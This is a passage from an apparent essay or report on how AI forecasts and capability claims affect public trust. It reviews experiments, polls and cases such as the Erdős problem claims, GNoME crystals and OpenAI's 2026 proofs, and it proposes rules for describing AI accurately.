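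These effects are small, and Battiston and colleagues could detect them because they had more than four times as many participants as Menon and Zhang. Menon and Zhang would probably have missed a shift of 2.6 points but detected one of 6.7 points. Each statement also ended by promising policies to match its prediction, so the promise may have moved opinion as much as the forecast did.

Seeing AI at work may persuade people in a way that reading about it doesn't. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) gave some of 1,041 working-age British adults direct exposure to generative AI. These participants liked the technology more than the others did and did not feel that their own jobs were at greater risk, but they became more supportive of progressive social policy and placed themselves further to the left. In another experiment, described by Battiston and colleagues, Anelli and co-authors showed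 workers videos of language models performing the most frequent core task of their occupation. The videos changed support for an automation tax and for AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution.

A demonstration changed some policy views in two experiments, while the forecast dates in Menon and Zhang's study had no detectable effect on policy views. The countries, policies and samples differed too much for a strict comparison, but the results suggest that a new model might change public opinion more than a new forecast would, as also seems to be true of officials.

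Longer arguments can also change people's views, at least in the short term. In March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes on the danger of superintelligence, then discussed it for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, a physicist who raised counterarguments. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked the audience how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or something similarly permanent, if companies developed it largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the event, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

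The median answer rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, although 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times. Newcomers moved most. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the arguments, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

Kestin and Soares had no control group, and people who have just listened to a speaker may feel some pressure to agree. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Audience members started at about 50%, whereas the median AI researcher in the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues answered 5% to a similar question. Kestin and Soares did not ask when superintelligence would arrive or check whether the change lasted.

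### Exaggeration and credibility

A forecast could affect how much people trust the forecaster even if it doesn't change their beliefs about AI. *The hype effect* describes an experiment in which 622 Americans each watched one of ten video segments about AI in self-driving cars or finance. The segments differed in how much they exaggerated, whether they showed good or bad outcomes, and whether the source was an international broadcaster, a scientific institution or neutral. Participants then rated the credibility of scientists, journalists and the source of the news.

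The degree of exaggeration had little direct effect on how credible participants found scientists. Participants' ratings of journalists and news sources depended more on their existing attitudes to AI, their emotions and who had made the video. Those who felt more anxious rated all three lower.

That last result doesn't show that frightening people makes them distrust scientists, because the researchers could randomly assign which video people watched but not how anxious they felt. People who already distrusted scientists might have found any news about AI more worrying. The 622 participants were also split among ten videos, and about 62 viewers per video is too few to detect a small difference between any two of them.

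The larger limitation is that viewers saw the exaggerated claim but did not see it fail. Someone who hears in 2024 that AI will surpass every human by the end of 2025 has no particular reason to trust the speaker less until 2026. The experiment is therefore evidence that hype does little immediate harm to scientists' credibility, as the earlier experiments on confident advisers would also suggest.

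People may be wary of AI news even when it contains no predictions. *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust* (Nikolova and Angrisani, 2025) reports a spring 2024 experiment in which 1,491 American adults each read three short texts adapted from news and science websites. Half read about AI and half about other science in the same three fields, and both groups then said how much they trusted each advance.

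| Field | AI text | Other science text | Trust in the AI advance, compared with the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | How babies learn language through rhythm | 0.75 standard deviations lower |
| Medicine | Software that finds cervical cancer in images | An mRNA treatment for ovarian cancer | 0.23 lower |
| Dating | Chatbots such as Replika | Brain chemistry in romantic love | 1.22 lower |

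The gaps for language and dating are large, since a gap of one standard deviation would mean that the typical reader of the AI text had less trust than roughly 84% of those who read the other text. Nikolova and Angrisani also asked about fear, excitement, understanding and benefit to humanity. In medicine, differences in these four answers accounted for about 90% of the small gap in trust. In language, they accounted for less than half of the gap, and fear mattered most.

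The paired texts differ in more than whether they involve AI. Trusting a discovery about oxytocin means believing it is true, whereas trusting a chatbot companion may mean thinking it is safe or good for people. The medical texts, which both describe ways of fighting cancer, are the closest match, and the gap was smallest for that pair.

All the texts in Nikolova and Angrisani's experiment describe research or products that already existed, and participants did not read about any failed predictions. The experiment therefore did not test forecasts or exaggeration. It is still relevant to the question of missed dates, because it shows that people can distrust AI news for reasons unrelated to anyone's forecasting record.

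### Why AI scientists get lower ratings

National surveys show the same problem. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) compared how American adults rated AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general from 1 to 5 on 13 qualities. AI scientists came last overall in both February 2024 and February 2025. The table gives the 2025 averages for seven of the qualities, and a higher score is always more favourable.

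| Quality | AI scientists | Scientists in general | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 0.59 |
| Benefit people like me | 3.34 | 3.88 | 0.54 |
| Avoid unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 0.52 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 0.52 |
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 0.26 |
| Catch mistakes | 3.22 | 3.37 | 0.15 |
| Take responsibility | 2.85 | 2.96 | 0.11 |

Walter and colleagues put the most weight on unintended consequences, where AI scientists scored lowest in both years. Americans apparently consider AI scientists competent but doubt that their work will benefit the public.

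The survey had no question about forecasts. If people rated AI scientists poorly because of broken promises, the gaps should be wide on competence, catching mistakes and taking responsibility, but they are the narrowest in the table. This is only a rough test, since people annoyed by broken promises might also call scientists untrustworthy.

The dates are a stronger reason for doubt. AI scientists were already getting low ratings in February 2024, two months before Musk's forecast for the end of 2025 and more than a year before Amodei's forecast about code, so those misses can't explain those early ratings. Some earlier misses, such as Geoffrey Hinton's remark about radiologists, could have contributed. But the overall rating of AI scientists did not change significantly over the following year.

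Liberals and conservatives disagree less about AI scientists than about climate scientists or scientists in general. In 2025 liberals rated scientists in general 0.85 points higher than conservatives did, but AI scientists only 0.28 points higher. In 2023 the gap for climate scientists was 1.32 points. Dror Walter said in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General* that AI had not become a partisan issue, "at least not yet".

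### The polls of autumn 2026

By autumn 2026 more of the well-known forecast deadlines had passed, but AI had also done some things much earlier than most forecasters had expected. A poll by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, found that 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, while only 8% thought it was developing too slowly. AP-NORC published the results on October 8 as *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). In a September poll by Quinnipiac University, 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

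Answers to questions like these can vary considerably with the wording. Our World in Data (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, therefore compared five surveys that asked about AI in different ways, and negative answers outnumbered positive ones in all five. Attitudes varied by region in a 32-country Ipsos survey that year, with people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI and people in Europe and North America more nervous.

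The polls show no sign that missed forecasts had led most Americans to ignore warnings, since people who had stopped believing forecasts of powerful AI would have less reason to call its development too fast or to fear for human survival. But neither question measures belief in AGI. A person could think AI is moving too fast because of fake videos or electricity bills, and "somewhat concerned" may mean very mild worry.

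American opinion was also negative long before 2026. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reviewed earlier polls and found that concern had consistently outweighed excitement and that most people already wanted regulation. Concern about risks also appeared to have grown in the few surveys that repeated their questions.

Researchers have found several other things that go with distrust of AI:

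- Concern varies with gender, trust in science generally, experience with tools such as ChatGPT, and belief in caution over unrestricted innovation, according to Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*.
- Many of the 6,056 Americans and Canadians surveyed for *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* think that AI harms consumers and replaces workers instead of helping them.
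- Some people have had a bad experience at home. One parent told the Institute for Family Studies that ChatGPT had "brainwashed our teen" and turned her against her family.

The parent's story comes from the Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The report also quotes a respondent who called AI a mistake and said "the creators of it have said so themselves". This person was hostile to AI because they believed the industry's warnings. The institute did not formally code the comments, and people who write comments are likely to feel strongly, so the quotations can't show how common either view is.

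It is also unclear how many people hear AGI forecasts, or remember them when the predicted date arrives. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, analysed AI coverage in three leading American newspapers and found that it was mostly cautious and focused more on everyday uses and current effects than on speculative futures. Coverage was more positive when the only people discussing a tool were its developers or sellers. Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* is more critical of the media as a whole. Both may be right, since these three newspapers are a small part of what people read and watch.

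The Covid-19 pandemic shows how easily a fall in trust can be wrongly blamed on inaccurate forecasts. Two influential models, from Imperial College London and the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation in Seattle, greatly overestimated outcomes such as daily deaths, according to *Model uncertainty, the COVID-19 pandemic, and the science-policy interface*. *Public views of coronavirus science and scientists* reports that trust in coronavirus science fell between March and November 2020. But lockdowns, political arguments and months of changing advice in the same period could also have reduced trust, and the survey partly relied on people's memories of how they had felt earlier in the year. To show that the forecasts caused the fall, researchers would have needed to follow the same people over time and find out which forecasts each person had heard.

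### Do missed dates make people ignore the next warning?

People often warn of a cry-wolf effect, in which failed warnings make the public less likely to believe later ones. No published experiment appears to have tested this with AGI dates. A simple experiment could show one group a forecaster's record of missed dates, a second group a mixed record that includes forecasts that proved too slow, and a third group no record, then compare how many people in each group believe the same new warning. Calculations like the earlier one, in which a single confident miss cut trust from 50% to 27%, show how a careful listener should respond. Without such a test, we don't know whether people actually respond that way.

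The best evidence on real-world false alarms comes from tornado warnings. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) studied tornadoes in the United States from 1986 to 2004 and found that they killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of past warnings had been false alarms. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths. Simmons and Sutter controlled for other differences between tornadoes and places, but they inferred people's loss of trust from the casualties rather than measuring it.

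A laboratory experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015), reported in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, found a less simple effect. Participants decided night after night whether to pay to salt a town's roads, using advice that was sometimes a false alarm. Very high and very low rates of false alarms led to worse decisions, but lowering the rate slightly made no significant difference. Telling participants the probability of freezing improved their decisions and made them more likely to follow the advice.

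Tornado warnings are easier to learn from than AGI forecasts. They come from one official service and expire within the hour, everyone can see whether a tornado came, and people know what to do about the next one. AGI forecasts come from many people with different records, take years to expire, and often end in dispute over whether they failed. People may therefore learn less from each missed forecast, or they may blame the whole field for the mistakes of its most vocal members.

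Climate deadlines are closer to AGI forecasts in these respects. In *Apocalypse Now? Communicating Extreme Forecasts*, David Rode and Paul Fischbeck (2021) collected 79 predictions of climate catastrophe made since 1970. The dates of 48 had passed by the end of 2020. About 43% of the predictions mentioned no uncertainty. Rode and Fischbeck argue that repeated failed predictions can undermine public trust in the underlying science, but they did not measure how people responded to the forecasts.

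The ratings collected by Walter and colleagues don't support a simple version of that argument. In November 2023, when most of those deadlines were long past, climate scientists scored 3.62 for trustworthiness, compared with 3.60 for scientists in general three months later. Many of the failed predictions had come from campaigners and public figures, whom the public may distinguish from scientists. The average also combines liberals, who rate climate scientists highly, with conservatives, who don't, and some of those conservatives may well cite the missed deadlines as a reason. Climate scientists might be trusted even more if nobody had made these predictions.

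AI kept improving after each missed AGI date, which could suggest that the forecasters were partly right. A tornado that misses a town leaves no such evidence. Someone who had dismissed Musk after 2025 had new reasons to take forecasts of powerful AI seriously nine months later, when OpenAI's system solved a Millennium Prize problem. Any effect of the missed forecasts on trust would therefore be hard to find in polls taken that autumn.

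### Admitting uncertainty

Forecasters may state a single confident date because they fear that admitting doubt will make people trust them less. The evidence suggests that the effect on trust depends mostly on how they express the doubt. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment with 1,122 people that used short texts about British unemployment, tigers in India and global temperature. Some people read a figure alone, while others read it with a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000 unemployed, or with a sentence saying that it could be somewhat higher or lower. The table gives average trust on a seven-point scale.

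| Version | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| Figure alone | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Figure with a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Figure "could be somewhat higher or lower" | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The small drop in trust after reading a range could have been chance, but the drop after the vague sentence was clear. When van der Bles and colleagues combined four experiments, a range did lower trust in the number slightly, by 0.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.55 for the vague sentence. The range had almost no effect on trust in the source. They then tested a range in a live BBC News article about unemployment, and the 1,531 readers who took part trusted the figure and the statisticians as much as before.

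Merely calling a figure "estimated" did no harm, but it did no good either, because readers didn't notice that the figure was uncertain.

These were facts about the present, which someone could in principle have measured exactly. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, repeated the test with forecasts. In May 2020 they told some of 2,309 British adults that about 591 people a day would die of Covid-19 in the coming week. Some of them also read a range of 371 to 1,081, and others read a vague sentence about uncertainty. A separate group read about deaths in the previous week. For both past and future deaths, the vague sentence lowered trust in the number, but the range did not. Neither affected trust in the people who produced the number.

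A larger experiment by the same team, with 10,519 people in 12 countries, did find that giving a range slightly lowered trust in a current Covid-19 figure, though not in its source. Kerr and colleagues also cite a contrary result from another study, in which people shown a range for future Covid-19 deaths expressed less trust in scientists generally than people shown a single number.

People react differently to forecasts given as ranges. An older review, *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, describes research in which between 25% and 49% of participants took ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, and between 8% and 20% took them as a sign of dishonesty or incompetence. An average effect on trust close to zero can therefore hide the fact that some people trust a forecaster more for giving a range and others trust the forecaster less.

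These experiments suggest that an AGI forecaster would lose less trust by saying "a 50% chance by 2030, and an 80% chance that it falls between 2027 and 2050" than by saying "probably around 2030, but nobody really knows". Gaertig and Simmons's experiments on advisers suggest the same.

None of the participants later learned whether the figures had been right, so the experiments can't show whether giving a range helps a forecaster keep readers' trust after being wrong. The ranges were also narrow compared with those in AI forecasts. Van der Bles and colleagues found that doubling the width of the unemployment range made little difference to readers, but the doubled range still extended only about 10% above and below the central figure. Eli Lifland's 80% range for the automated coder spans 43 years. Readers might take that as honesty or as a sign that Lifland doesn't know, and no experiment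 has tested which.

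## Proposed rules for describing what AI can do now

Claims about what AI can do now are easier to check than forecasts, but several prominent claims since 2023 misled the public, usually because they omitted a fact that specialists later supplied. Most of the proposed rules for describing AI are meant to get such facts into the first announcement.

### GPT-5 and the Erdős problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind more than a thousand problems, some deep and some minor. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester runs a website that lists each one as solved or open. In October 2025 Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, thought that problem 339 looked too easy to have stayed open. He asked ChatGPT, which pointed him to a published solution. He and Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, then used ChatGPT to dig up solutions to nine more problems and partial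 solutions to another 11, according to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*

Sellke accurately described the ten problems as "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", all of them "open for decades". eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* quotes both descriptions. Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation" and explained that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a paper that solved the problem. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the episode "embarrassing". Nusca's *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (2025) reports that Weil's post soon disappeared and that OpenAI staff who had spread the claim apologised.

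The Decoder reported that another OpenAI researcher, Sébastien Bubeck, used the phrase "found solutions" even though he knew what GPT-5 had done. The phrase can mean either looking solutions up or working them out, and readers of an AI company's announcement will probably assume the second.

Some critics overcorrected. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had "regurgitated" answers from the internet "as its own". But ChatGPT's answer to Sawhney had mentioned a reference, and people at OpenAI, not the model, presented the results as discoveries. The search was also difficult. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), which describes the work under the heading "Literature search", reports that Erdős had posed problem 339 in a 100-page paper with roughly 700 citations. Weil could have made an accurate and still impressive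 claim by writing that GPT-5 had found published solutions to ten problems that a specialist website listed as open.

### Counting the failures

Two months later, two AI enthusiasts made a similar mistake. On Christmas morning Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, announced what he and his friend Liam Price believed was the first Erdős problem solved by a language model alone. Within hours another user of Bloom's site pointed out that Erdős had settled it in 1977. Barreto admitted the error and asked everyone to search the literature more carefully. By January 4 the pair had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve a different problem, and this time nobody could find an earlier proof. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes both attempts.

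Even a new solution to a problem that has been open for 50 years can be less impressive than it sounds, because people may not have tried to solve it. The mathematician Terence Tao warns that many of the easier Erdős problems have never had serious study, according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos problem*.

Tao is also concerned that people rarely report failures. Researchers whose AI tool makes no progress on a problem have little reason to say so, and if they do, few people share the post. The reports that reach the public are therefore, in Tao's words, "highly skewed towards the positive results".

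Google DeepMind has published the missing numbers for some of its work. In January 2026 a team it led reported testing Gemini on 700 problems listed as open. Gemini solved four and found existing solutions to nine more. In May another DeepMind team reported that its best agent had solved 9 of 353 problems, or 2.5%, at a "per-problem cost of a few hundred dollars". That phrase is ambiguous, but if it means $300 for each problem attempted, the whole run cost about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 for each problem solved.

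OpenAI also announced its results more carefully in 2026. On May 20 it published a counterexample to Erdős's "unit distance" conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly the same distance apart. In a companion paper, nine mathematicians checked the proof and assessed its importance, so readers did not have to rely on the company's word for either. One of them, Timothy Gowers, wrote that he would have recommended the proof to a leading journal "without any hesitation".

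### The new materials of 2023

In November 2023 Google DeepMind announced that its AI system GNoME had discovered 2.2 million new crystals, about 380,000 of them stable enough to be promising candidates for laboratories to make. The company compared this to nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge. On the same day, a team from Berkeley reported in *Nature* that in 17 days its robotic laboratory, A-Lab, had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted.

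Specialists disputed the word "new". Most of GNoME's crystals were predictions that certain arrangements of atoms would be stable. The materials scientists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined them in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024) and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were novel, credible and useful. DeepMind stood by its paper.

Josh Leeman and colleagues re-examined A-Lab's X-ray data for *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024) and concluded that the laboratory had made no new materials. About two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds in which atoms of different elements share the same positions at random. The predictions had given each element its own positions, and the laboratory's software had not distinguished the predicted structures from the known ones. Gerbrand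 Ceder, who led the Berkeley project, accepted that a person could analyse the samples better, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

The A-Lab paper named the system, reported the number of attempts and passed peer review. A journalist who read every page could still have repeated the paper's mistake, because finding it required expertise in crystal structures.

### What a machine-checked proof establishes

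Mathematicians can rule out logical errors in a proof almost entirely by writing the definitions, theorem and proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. If Lean accepts the proof, the theorem as written follows from the axioms. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes and Yang–Mills proofs of 2026 both passed this check.

Lean doesn't check whether the theorem as written is the one people care about. Suppose someone wants to prove Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but mistakenly defines "prime" to include every odd number. The theorem becomes trivial, since any even number is 1 plus an odd number, and Lean will accept the proof. A person has to notice that the definition is wrong.

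The Yang–Mills proof shows that this is a practical concern. OpenAI proved that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Five outside experts agreed to review the result before its release. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, November 3, 2026) explains that they compared the proof's definitions with the standard ones in physics and mathematics. In a later statement, Douglas and colleagues reported that OpenAI's formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the proof.

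Only the committee's extra tests showed that the claim was sound. It also covered only half of a Millennium Prize problem. The other half, which concerns the "mass gap", was still open in late November.

The committee's caution kept other researchers from examining the proof while they waited. In early November it planned to release the Lean version first and withhold 1,147 pages of written material, according to Lausson (2026), in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*. On November 25, after much criticism, it released everything it still held, marked as unassessed. It still favours a short, fixed delay for checking, but thinks the physics community should decide the policy.

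A correct proof can also be almost impossible to read. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working in a private capacity, used AI to prove a result about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. Scientific American reported that the proof checker Lean had verified the proof by August 22, but that the English explanation was barely readable. Buckmaster apologised for publishing one paper that "can only be described as AI slop".

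### Credit, human help and importance

OpenAI's September 8, 2026 announcement of its Navier–Stokes proof shows something else that Lean leaves open. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids with friction move. The proof shows that a smooth outside force can drive a fluid from rest to infinite speed in a finite time. The official statement of the prize problem allows such a force, so the proof settles the problem.

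The agents needed 88 hours, but Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already spent years developing the method, which builds such solutions from an infinite series of layers. Their version needed a rough force, and the remaining step was to make the force smooth. Both OpenAI and the Buckmaster team relied heavily on this work, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. OpenAI does not name either of them in the main text of its announcement.

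Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had adopted the pair's approach after hearing of their progress. Bubeck denied this at a press briefing, saying "We did not use their prompt or models or proof" (Howlett, *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*). In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that it had begun work after hearing a rumour about the pair, and recognised their priority on one version of the Euler problem. It said it could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models, but thought this unlikely. According to Live Science, OpenAI has also said that Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool in the preceding two months could not have influenced the model. Outsiders would need records from the companies and the mathematicians to settle the dispute.

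OpenAI was more open about how people had steered the AI agents that found the proof. Its researchers chose the problems and told separate groups of agents to look for a proof or a disproof. After about 100 agents solved a version of the Euler problem, the researchers moved others to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. They also used OpenAI's Codex tool to pass useful ideas between groups.

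Any account of the 88 hours should also give the number of agents and the computing cost. About 10,000 agents worked at once in the successful group. If all of them had run throughout, they would have used 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 years of continuous work by one agent. Bubeck put the computing cost at several million dollars.

Newspapers had trouble explaining why the result matters. The proof shows a limit of the equations, which treat fluids as perfectly continuous, although real fluids consist of molecules. The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* suggested instead that, at least theoretically, the laws of physics would break down under certain conditions. The proof has no immediate practical consequences, but mathematicians value it because they had wondered for about 90 years whether the equations could break down.

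Mathematicians have also tried to agree on principles for all such work. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, by 16 mathematicians, makes recommendations to researchers, institutions, governments and industry. Its concerns include the reliability of automatically generated results and who gets credit for them. The blogger profbachman objects in *The Leiden Declaration* that none of the declaration's recommendations would stop AI-generated proofs from diluting the credit people receive.

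### When the doubters are wrong

People can also misdescribe AI by dismissing what it does. In October 2026 Chandra and colleagues published *TheoPhysEval*, a test of 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right, at an average cost of under $3 each. The graders at first marked several of its correct answers wrong because the human solutions they were checking against contained errors.

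If the graders had stopped there, they would have published a lower score and blamed the model for their own mistakes. If they had wrongly marked three answers, for example, the score would have been 46 out of 50 instead of 49. As AI approaches the level of the people who write the tests, more of the apparent errors will be mistakes in the answer key. However, the test covers well-defined calculations and doesn't show whether a model can choose a good research question.

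Accurate statements about AI's limits can also go out of date quickly. In early 2026 Scientific American wrote that AI was "still nowhere near being able to solve major open problems in math". OpenAI's unit distance result appeared in May, and its Navier–Stokes proof in September. Quoting the magazine that autumn without giving the statement's date would have misinformed readers.

Even a paper against hype made this kind of mistake. In *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, Thais (2024) wrote, citing research from 2019, that developers had tested "only a handful of prototype vehicles" without drivers on public roads. By 2024 Waymo was selling driverless rides in several American cities, and by November 2026 it was giving more than half a million a week.

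### The rules and their authors

The most detailed rules come from a draft code of conduct published by rewrilab for people who explain AI to the public, including journalists and ethicists. Under this code, they should give the model, tool and prompt behind any example, and the date if the example is old. They should never judge performance from a single try. Before describing a limitation, they should check whether newer research confirms it still exists. They should read the original paper instead of media reports, and make sure its methods support its conclusions. When new evidence appears, they should correct what they have published.

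Wilson (2025), in *NLP Meets the World*, advises researchers in natural language processing, the field that produced chatbots, to explain what they mean by words such as "reason" and "predict", or to choose words that don't suggest a mind. When they cite a benchmark, they should describe what it measures. Wilson would still tolerate everyday shorthand, since people also talk about lamps and umbrellas as if they had minds. He points out that some arguments against machine thought would rule out human thought too. One paper argued that models can't think because their accuracy collapses on complex tasks, but human brains also have limits on the complexity they can handle.

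Thais defines hype as any claim about AI's performance or abilities that lacks proper evidence or theory. By this standard, a developer whose model does well on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, should report the score and not say that the model "understands language". Thais also argues that developers should have to prove that a system works before anyone uses it.

The rule about interests appears in *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism*, a 2022 checklist by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan. They warn against treating company spokespeople and researchers as neutral parties. Readers should be able to see who ran a test and who gains from the result.

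| Rule | Source | A case where it would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Name the model and the test date | rewrilab | Old statements about what AI can't do in mathematics |
| Report the number of attempts | rewrilab | Lists of solved Erdős problems |
| Don't call a benchmark score "understanding" | Thais, Wilson | Claims based on MMLU |
| Read the paper and check its methods | rewrilab | GNoME's "new" crystals |
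| Disclose interests | Kapoor and Narayanan | Weil's post about his own company's model |

The rule about papers needs an exception for good reporting. The rewrilab code lists Quanta Magazine among the publications that people should not rely on, but someone who read only OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement would have missed Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's part in the result. Good reporters ask people the authors did not mention. The table also omits the most useful rule for the Erdős and materials claims, which is to ask an independent specialist before calling a result new.

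### Which rules have evidence behind them

Neither Wilson nor Thais tested whether these recommendations change what the public believes, and Wilson doubts that one researcher's moderation would shift public perception of the field. *The challenges and writing practices of communicating artificial intelligence and machine learning* (Gallagher, Avgoustopoulos and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 108 people who work on machine learning about hype, technical communication and the pressure to publish. It describes how they write, including their use of videos and social media, but does not recommend any practice. The interviews cannot show which habits leave readers better informed.

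The best evidence for the rules comes from other fields. Evidence from medicine supports the rule of reporting every attempt, because researchers there have to register large clinical trials before they know the results. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) studied large heart-disease trials funded by the US government. Before 2000, when registration became standard, 17 of 30 trials found a significant benefit, compared with 2 of 25 afterwards. Other changes in medicine may explain part of the fall, but one would expect a fall if researchers had previously been free to emphasise their best results.

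Studies of health news also give good reason to look past press releases. Petroc Sumner and colleagues (2014) compared health stories in the British press with the universities' press releases and the original papers. When a release exaggerated a claim about cause and effect, 81% of the news stories did too, compared with 18% when the release did not. A later randomised trial with nine British press offices, by Rachel Adams and colleagues (2019), found that more careful wording tended to carry through to the news, with no sign that it reduced coverage. The offices didn't always make the changes assigned to them, which weakens the comparison. Even so, careful wording by a company's press office may prevent more exaggeration than many journalists can correct later.

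The evidence for avoiding words that suggest a mind is weaker. Nanna Inie and colleagues (2024) showed 954 people descriptions of invented AI products, with or without such words. Overall, participants were no more likely to trust the products described in human terms. But the experiment measured trust, and people could trust two products equally while believing they can do different things. Replacing "understands" with a test score still makes the claim easier to check.

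Disclosing interests can backfire. In an experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005), people estimated the value of jars of coins with help from advisers, some of whom earned more if the estimates were too high. These advisers exaggerated more when they had to disclose their incentive, and their listeners did not discount the advice enough to offset the exaggeration. Disclosure therefore works better with an independent check than in place of one.

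The reason to name the model and date is that, without them, nobody can repeat the test or tell whether a newer model has made the result obsolete.

### Who enforces them

Nobody enforces the rewrilab code or Wilson's recommendations. In the Erdős case, public embarrassment took the place of enforcement, but few claims have a critic as well placed as Bloom. He ran the website that OpenAI had cited, so he could say with authority what "open" meant, and the head of a rival company joined in the criticism.

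After OpenAI approached some mathematicians about an external board, nine prominent researchers formed the independent Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (2026), intended as a standing body to advise companies on presenting and releasing results. Its members take no payment and it publishes its recommendations, but it has no power over any company.

That limit became clear on October 6, when OpenAI released more than 700 files of mathematical work. The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026) objected that the advisory group had told companies not to test advanced problems on internal models at all, and called the release "a demonstration of power". The association opposes this way of doing mathematics altogether, so it is not a neutral judge of how well OpenAI presented the results.

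The Yang–Mills committee had more influence because OpenAI had given it the proof before publication. The committee could hold the material back, test the theorem and publish its criticisms. That power depended on OpenAI's cooperation, because the company could have posted the proof itself.

Thais would add independent audits by auditors who don't assume from the start that the system works. She also wants regulators to use existing laws on fraud, product liability and consumer protection. These laws can be used against a company that lies about a product, as in the American cases over false AI claims to investors, but are much less likely to be used against an executive who writes "unsolved" instead of "listed as open".

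### Rewriting a headline

Suppose a company issues a press release headed "AI now understands chemistry better than chemists". According to its paper, the company gave its model, Orrin 3, a multiple-choice test of 200 questions in October 2026. The model took the test five times and scored 91%, 85%, 83%, 82% and 79%. The company mentions only the 91% in the press release. Forty chemists, working without reference books, averaged 82%.

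| Change | Headline |
|---|---|
| Original | AI now understands chemistry better than chemists |
| Name the model and date | Orrin 3 understood chemistry better than chemists in October 2026 |
| Describe the test | Orrin 3 beat chemists on a multiple-choice chemistry test in October 2026 |
| Count every attempt | Orrin 3 averaged 84% on a chemistry test in October 2026, against 82% for chemists |
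| Read the paper | Orrin 3 about level with chemists who had no reference books in October 2026 test |
| Disclose interests | Orrin 3 about level with chemists in its developer's October 2026 test |

The word "beat" has to be removed because the two-point gap amounts to four questions, while the model's scores varied by 24 questions between attempts. The last headline is too short to include every detail, so the article's first sentence should say that the test was multiple-choice, the model took it five times and the chemists had no books. A sceptic's headline, "AI still can't do chemistry", would need just as much rewriting, because the model did about as well as the chemists on this test.

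## Proposed rules for stating timelines, and the dispute over short ones

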